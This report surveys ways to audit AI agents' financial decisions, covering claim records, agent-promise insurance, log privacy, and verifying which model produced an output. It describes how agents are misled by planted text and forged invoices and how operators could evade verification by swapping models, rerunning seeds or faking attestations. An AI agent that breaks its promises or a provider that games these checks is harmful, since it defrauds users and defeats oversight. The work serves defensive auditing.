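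The links show which reports an agent received, but not which ones affected its decision. An examiner could measure the income report's effect by removing it and rerunning the underwriting agent. For cases where some messages are missing, *AUDITA* (2026) proposes calculating each party's causal involvement under every combination of missing messages that fits the verified records. The lowest result is the least involvement consistent with those records.

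Recovering the missing information from the agents' output is much less reliable. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text. When the researchers removed all agent names from the output, the method scored only 21.5 to 24.5% on attribution, though other methods scored at most 4.2%.

### How Pramāṇa checks an underwriting record

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard format for the individual claims behind a decision, so that an auditor can check each one again later. Its worked example is an insurance application, and it produces three records:

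- A measurement claim gives the applicant's debt share, credit score and claims history, with a link to the source. The checker retrieves the source and compares the values.
- An inference claim states that the applicant qualifies for a certain price because the debt share is below 40%, the credit score is at least 700, and there were no claims in three years. The checker applies the named rule again.
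- A citation claim quotes the company's policy and includes a hash of the full text. The checker confirms that the quotation is there and that the policy has not changed.

Each check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Ordinary code can repeat the first and last checks exactly. The inference check is also exactly repeatable if the company's rule is a program, but a language model may give a different answer the second time.

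This covers the inputs and rules in the minimum record well. The underwriting example leaves out retries and the exact reports the agents sent each other, and Kadaboina assigns consent to a separate protocol. All three claims passed, but against simulated data sources, so the example demonstrates the format but doesn't show how it would perform at an insurer.

For the mortgage, Pramāṇa could verify the 35.3% against payroll records and confirm that it was below the 43% limit. It could not determine whether the difference between stated and verified income should have worried the lender. Kadaboina likewise writes that the format checks how an agent documented a decision, and that a regulator still has to judge whether the rule was sound.

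### Insurance that pays when an agent breaks a promise

Hua and colleagues use tamper-evident logs to compensate users. In their system, an agent's provider promises that the agent will follow certain rules, and puts money in a smart contract to back the promise. For example, the provider might promise that the agent will pay only listed merchants and never more than $500 at a time. A program φ checks the log T against the settings θ, which here are the list and the limit:

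φ(T; θ) = satisfied or violated

A claim works as follows:

1. The provider registers hashes of φ and θ, sets a fixed payout and deposits the money. A deposit of 1 ether with a payout of 0.1 ether covers ten claims.
2. Software around the agent records each tool call, permission and result. After every record, it sends the user a signed hash of the log so far. It also sends a signed notice before each call, so the provider can't run a call and leave it out.
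3. The software regularly puts hashes of the log on the blockchain, which helps users who didn't save the signed ones.
4. A user who discovers a breach files a claim and deposits a bond, which discourages false claims.
5. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the hashes and runs φ.
6. If the agent broke the promise, the contract pays the user and returns the bond. If not, the provider receives the bond. The user also wins if the provider sends no log or an altered one.

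Hua and colleagues built the system on Base. Recording each tool call with signed hashes added less than 80 milliseconds, and blockchain fees were less than a cent per session. The verifier took about 0.3 seconds to check a log of 10,000 records.

They then tested how often the system could detect violations in three sets of simulated tasks. With the original logs, it detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. Changing the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts as structured data raised this to 79.8%. The table combines the results for the different models.

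| Tasks | Runs with a violation | Detected with original records | Detected with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks through planted text) | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | 399, not tested again |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The whole improvement came from the customer-service tasks. The agent originally asked for permission in ordinary conversation, and a fixed program could not reliably determine from a reply such as "yes, go ahead" which change the customer had approved. Hua and colleagues gave the agent a tool for requesting permission that stores the answer as data, so the program could compare the approval with the action. False alarms rose only from 20 to 22 in 298 runs without a violation.

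The 79.8% depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since AgentDojo supplied 60% of the violations and was easy from the start. Hua and colleagues used three language models to label violations in the other two sets. These labels matched those of human reviewers in 51 of 60 sampled runs, so the detection rates contain some error.

Hua and colleagues suggest that a promise about recipients and amounts could have covered both the May 4 theft through Bankrbot and Lobstar Wilde's gift. The verifier would need to know only where the tokens went and how many were sent. This is a major advantage because it is hard to establish why an agent sent them. But a fixed payout may be far below the loss, and Lobstar Wilde's owner operated the agent himself, so any payout to him would have come from his own deposit.

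The system also relies on the provider to install the recording software correctly and on the verifier to be honest. It can't determine whether an agent kept a vague promise, such as "make sensible investments". A dishonest provider could make its own agent break a promise, then file claims under another name and empty the deposit before real victims claim. Users can also trick an agent into breaking a promise to collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises even under attack, but a provider would have to include the cost of these payouts in its prices.

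### Privacy and trade secrets

The information that best explains a decision is often the most sensitive. A lending agent's context contains bank statements and income records, and a trading agent's context may reveal a strategy that competitors could copy. Public strategies, like those in DX Terminal Pro, help both auditors and attackers.

Publishing only hashes hides most of this, but not short or predictable values. Credit scores normally run from 300 to 850, so anyone can hash all 551 possibilities and see which one matches. Appending a long random number to each value before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. Alternatively, a group of firms can restrict who reads the log. *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (Kurz and Magg, 2025) proposes a permissioned ledger that only internal controllers and supervisors could inspect. Outsiders would have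 to trust the group that runs it.

The Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with a separate key, so a firm can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. The auditor can confirm that those entries match the anchored hashes without reading the others. But the firm chooses which entries to disclose, so an auditor should be able to select entries independently, for instance by starting from payments on the blockchain. If a court orders the firm to hand over the key for a whole batch, every entry in that batch becomes readable.

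Deleting personal data is harder when a log is supposed to be permanent. The firm can destroy the encryption keys, which makes the entries unreadable but leaves the hashes in place. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the EU's data protection law, because compliance depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details still identify someone. Destroying the keys also destroys evidence that the customer might need in a later dispute.

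The Flight Recorder omits the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that the form of this reasoning varies between models, that it may contain private or proprietary information, and that some providers may prohibit customers from logging it. Omitting it matters less to an auditor than omitting the context would, because stated reasoning is weak evidence of what caused a decision. An auditor needs the context to rerun the decision or test what influenced it.

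How much to store should depend on the decision. For a one-cent data purchase, the recipient, amount, spending rule and a hash of the request are probably enough. A loan refusal justifies keeping the full context, encrypted, because the applicant may challenge the refusal and the lender has to give accurate reasons. The lender can give those reasons without publishing its scoring model, and can show the model to an examiner in confidence. Since lenders can protect trade secrets by restricting who reads a record, secrecy is a poor reason not to create one.

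## Proving which model produced a decision

A lender can log which model version made a decision, but it usually has to rely on the provider to report the version truthfully. If the provider ran a cheaper model than the one it reported, a tamper-evident log will preserve the wrong name. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that save a provider money, including a smaller model at busy times, weights stored with fewer bits (quantisation), a shortened context, and a cached answer to a similar request. Customers can't reliably detect these substitutions from the text they receive.

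The difference can affect an agent's actions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched the reference version's tool-calling behaviour only 61 to 72% of the time. A provider's signature on each response, as in sign-c, would not prove which model produced it, because the provider could also sign a substitute model's output.

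Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim that needs proof as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, F is the model's computation, W is its weights, x is the prompt, including any standing instructions, and r is the random seed for sampling.

### Why the same model gives different outputs

The obvious check is to run F again and compare the results, but the results may differ even if everyone is honest. One reason is sampling, in which software picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the model's probabilities. Reusing the random seed repeats the same picks. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness from sampling, so the software always takes the most probable token.

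Rounding causes differences even at temperature zero. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but the order of additions still affects the result.

That order often depends on how many requests the server is processing together (the batch size). The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changes in batch size as the main cause of varying outputs at temperature zero. It rejects the common explanation that parallel GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the usual calculations for running a language model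 don't depend on which core finishes first. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that, in models that use only some of their components for each token, tiny numerical changes can also alter which components are used.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After one token differs, the model continues from different text, so the answers usually diverge quickly. For the same reason, a trading agent that is almost undecided between buying and waiting could make a different choice when given the same input again.

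Forcing the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a separate speed test it increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report a larger slowdown in a different test. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, total output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens a second. They propose generating text at full speed, rechecking short stretches with fixed-order addition, and going back to the last matching token if the check finds a difference.

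### Re-execution with a challenge period

If outputs are exactly repeatable, a system can accept them provisionally and penalise an operator when someone shows that a rerun gives a different result. EigenAI, built by Eigen Labs, works this way. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe the process:

1. The client signs a request that specifies the model, software, GPU type, driver version, sampling settings and seed.
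2. An operator, who has deposited a stake, runs the model with exactly those settings. EigenAI's own GPU routines always add numbers in the same order.
3. The operator encrypts the request and output and posts them to EigenDA, a data store, with a signed receipt containing a hash of each.
4. During a challenge period, anyone can request a rerun. A "light audit" by a few verifiers carries no penalty. A full challenge goes to a committee chosen in proportion to the verifiers' stakes.
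5. Each committee member starts the approved software in an enclave. Several parties hold shares of the decryption key and release them only to an enclave that proves it is running that software.
6. The enclaves decrypt the request, run it again and compare the outputs byte by byte. If at least two thirds of the committee gets the operator's output, it stands. Otherwise, the operator loses its stake and the committee's majority output replaces the original.

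One honest verifier is enough to detect a false result, and the operator loses its stake if more than a third of the committee gets a different output. Dishonest verifiers with that share could also punish an honest operator, so the design relies on honest participants holding at least two thirds of the stake. Someone also has to request a rerun. The client can do so when an output looks wrong, but outsiders can't read the encrypted posts and can only pick results at random.

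Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs. The outputs and intermediate scores matched exactly in all 10,000 runs. They also matched when the researchers varied the batch size by 20% or ran other work on the GPUs. None matched between an H100 and the older A100, so verifiers need the same type of GPU as the operator. Generating a complete response took 1.8% longer than with Nvidia's standard routines.

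These results come from the developers' own evaluation. If the runs were independent, 10,000 matches would rule out a mismatch rate above about 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 mismatches in a million honest responses. Faulty memory caused mismatches during testing until the developers turned on error correction, so an honest operator could lose its stake because of a hardware fault. The 1.8% overhead is hard to compare with the 56% loss that Gond and colleagues measured, because the two evaluations used different software and baselines. The developers also set out to measure the cost of challenges, but they report no figure for it.

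EigenAI's privacy is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper lists the operator as having no access to readable text, but the operator runs the request before encrypting the record. Outsiders cannot read the prompt, but the operator can unless it also uses an enclave.

### Comparing outputs that don't match exactly

Verifiers with different hardware can measure how far an output differs from their own. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and verifier share a seed. The verifier calculates a score for each possible token i,

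zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's raw score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number from the seed. It then subtracts the score of the provider's token from the highest score. The result is zero if both chose the same token, small if rounding tipped a near tie, and usually large if the provider used another model.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in tests. After 300 tokens, the method separated ordinary outputs from those of a model reduced to 4-bit weights almost perfectly. It works well against a provider that always serves a cheaper model. It is less suited to catching one altered payment, because it averages scores over many tokens and would accept either choice if the model rated buying and selling almost equally.

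*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead checks a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text. A dishonest provider could write a payment command itself, run the model over it, and produce a matching fingerprint. All these methods require the verifier to have the model's weights, so most customers of closed models can't use them.

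### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation doesn't require anyone to repeat the computation. When an enclave starts, the processor hashes the program loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks that the signature is genuine and recent and that the hash matches the approved program, then sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The hash, or a check within the approved program, must also cover the weights, because otherwise the program could load a different model. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) cites Tinfoil's Modelwrap as a system that links the weights to the attested program.

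Attestation with protected GPUs adds little overhead and works with large closed models. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput on H100 GPUs. The attestation is available as soon as the response is, and outputs don't have to be repeatable. The main limit on model size is the memory of the protected GPUs.

The customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the hardware's resistance to physical attack. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel processors and used them to fake attestations, including for workloads that were supposed to run on protected Nvidia GPUs. The attack requires physical access to the server. The operator, which attestation is meant to check, has that access if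 it uses its own machines.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights or relying on special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the weights. After each response, it calculates a proof that the committed weights produce the output from the prompt. The customer can check the proof using only the commitment, prompt and output.

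These proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B, of n × n numbers. Instead of multiplying them again, a checker can pick a random list of numbers v and test whether

A(Bv) = Cv

This takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, or 75 million instead of 125 billion for n = 5,000. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, keeping only remainders after division by p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions of this idea, in which the checker doesn't need the matrices either.

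The proof needs one correct result for every step, so developers rewrite the model to use whole numbers. Two systems from November 2026 show how fast this field is moving. Anthropic's FlashProve can prove responses from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model. The table also includes a measurement from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) of zkLLM, a 2024 system.

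| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Proving time | 388 seconds per run | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Compute compared with running the model | Not measured | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
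| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

FlashProve is fast because it proves 24 requests together. A full batch takes almost four minutes, so a single customer may wait much longer than nine seconds. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens in under seven minutes, but about 20,000 of its proofs together would reveal a closed model's weights, so it suits open models.

Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, roughly ten times the median agent payment. At that price, proving all 7.5 million model calls in DX Terminal Pro would cost $480,000. Proving only the 300,000 or so that led to blockchain actions would cost about $19,000.

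FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, too few for many agents, and doesn't support random sampling. By default, each proof covers only one token of the response, but a payment address is several tokens long. An optional setting covers the whole response, though it accepts some tokens that the model did not rank highest. Sable covers the whole response, including sampling from a seed that the provider didn't choose.

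Both systems prove the whole-number version of the model, which behaves differently from the original. The most probable token in Sable's version matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary responses matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. To prove its responses this way, a provider has to serve the whole-number version. Ticong adds that customers need to get the commitment from someone they trust, because a dishonest service could supply a commitment to the cheaper model.

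Song's FlashProve-Next avoids the rewriting by proving random samples of the original computation. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. This guarantee is too weak for payments, because a recipient's address is a small part of most responses and a provider could change it within that limit. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, with a similar increase in proving work.

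The security of a zero-knowledge proof rests on mathematics, but the software that implements it can contain mistakes. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in the proof-checking language Lean, but the proof doesn't cover the fast program used for everyday checks. Both November systems are also too new to have had much outside scrutiny.

| | Re-execution (EigenAI) | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proofs |
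|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer trusts | Holders of two thirds of the stake, and enclaves for privacy | The chip maker and the server's physical security | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Extra cost | 1.8% more time, plus any reruns | 4 to 8% less throughput | 41 to 94 times the computation |
| When the result is certain | After the challenge period | Immediately | Minutes later |
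| Feasible model size | Any model that verifiers can run | Any model that fits on protected GPUs | 400 billion parameters, with a short context |
| Known weakness | Fails across GPU types | Physical attacks such as TEE.fail | Possible software errors |

### A valid proof of a harmful decision

Alves and colleagues present verified inference as a foundation for trustworthy trading bots and treasury managers. But the equation y = F(W, x, r) can hold even when the prompt x contains false information, so a proof, like a provider's signature, doesn't show that the prompt was true. In Choi and colleagues' test, forged facts misled the agent, but each wrong action was the model's real output for its context, so a proof of it would have been valid. EigenAI's requests can include hashes of outside documents, which show what the agent read, but not whether it was true.

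A dishonest operator who can choose the seed may not need to deceive the model, because they can rerun it until it makes the decision they want. If the model makes a certain bad trade in 2% of runs, the operator will need about 50 attempts on average to get it, and can then publish a valid proof of that run alone. EigenAI prevents this by having the client fix the seed in advance. Attestation would not prevent it without a fixed seed or a record of every run.

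Verified inference exposes a response that a malicious router has altered, as a provider's signature would, but only if the owner waits for the proof before paying. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that FlashProve creates its proof after the response, so an altered response can arrive first. Verification also makes safety tests more useful, because an error rate measured on one model means little if the provider runs a different one.

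A smart contract could not easily enforce this wait by itself, because proofs of 19 or 135 megabytes are far too large for an Ethereum transaction. The contract would have to rely on someone else to check them. Solberg plans to compress Sable's proofs but has built only part of the method.

### Penalties after an irreversible payment

EigenAI relies on penalties to discourage false results. Let G be what an operator gains by cheating, S the stake it could lose, and π the probability of a successful challenge. Alves and colleagues calculate the operator's expected gain as

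(1 − π)G − πS

This assumes that an operator who gets caught loses the gain. If the false output has already caused a confirmed payment to the operator's own address, the operator keeps the money and the expected gain is

G − πS

The table shows how likely a challenge must be to make cheating unprofitable, with a stake of $1 million.

| Gain from cheating | If a caught operator loses the gain | If the operator keeps it |
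|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | More than 4.8% | More than 5% |
| $500,000 | More than 33.3% | More than 50% |
| $2 million | More than 66.7% | Impossible |

The stake also doesn't automatically compensate the victim. In EigenAI, challengers and verifiers each receive a share of it, and the rest may be destroyed or go to EigenLayer, the network that holds the stakes. A victim who files the challenge gets the challenger's share. If that share were 20% of a $1 million stake, a victim who lost $300,000 would recover $200,000. Full compensation would require a stake of $1.5 million, or more if the operator cheated several clients at once.

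If a forged invoice deceives the model, every honest rerun gives the same output, so the challenge fails and the operator keeps its stake. Hua and colleagues propose insurance that would be more useful here, because it pays when an agent breaks a rule about recipients or amounts, even if the model ran correctly.

An owner can hold the payment until the challenge period ends or the proof arrives, so that they don't have to rely on compensation if the result is false. Waiting is reasonable for a monthly invoice, but a trading agent that waited would often miss the price it wanted. It needs either attestation, which is immediate, or a stake larger than the trade.
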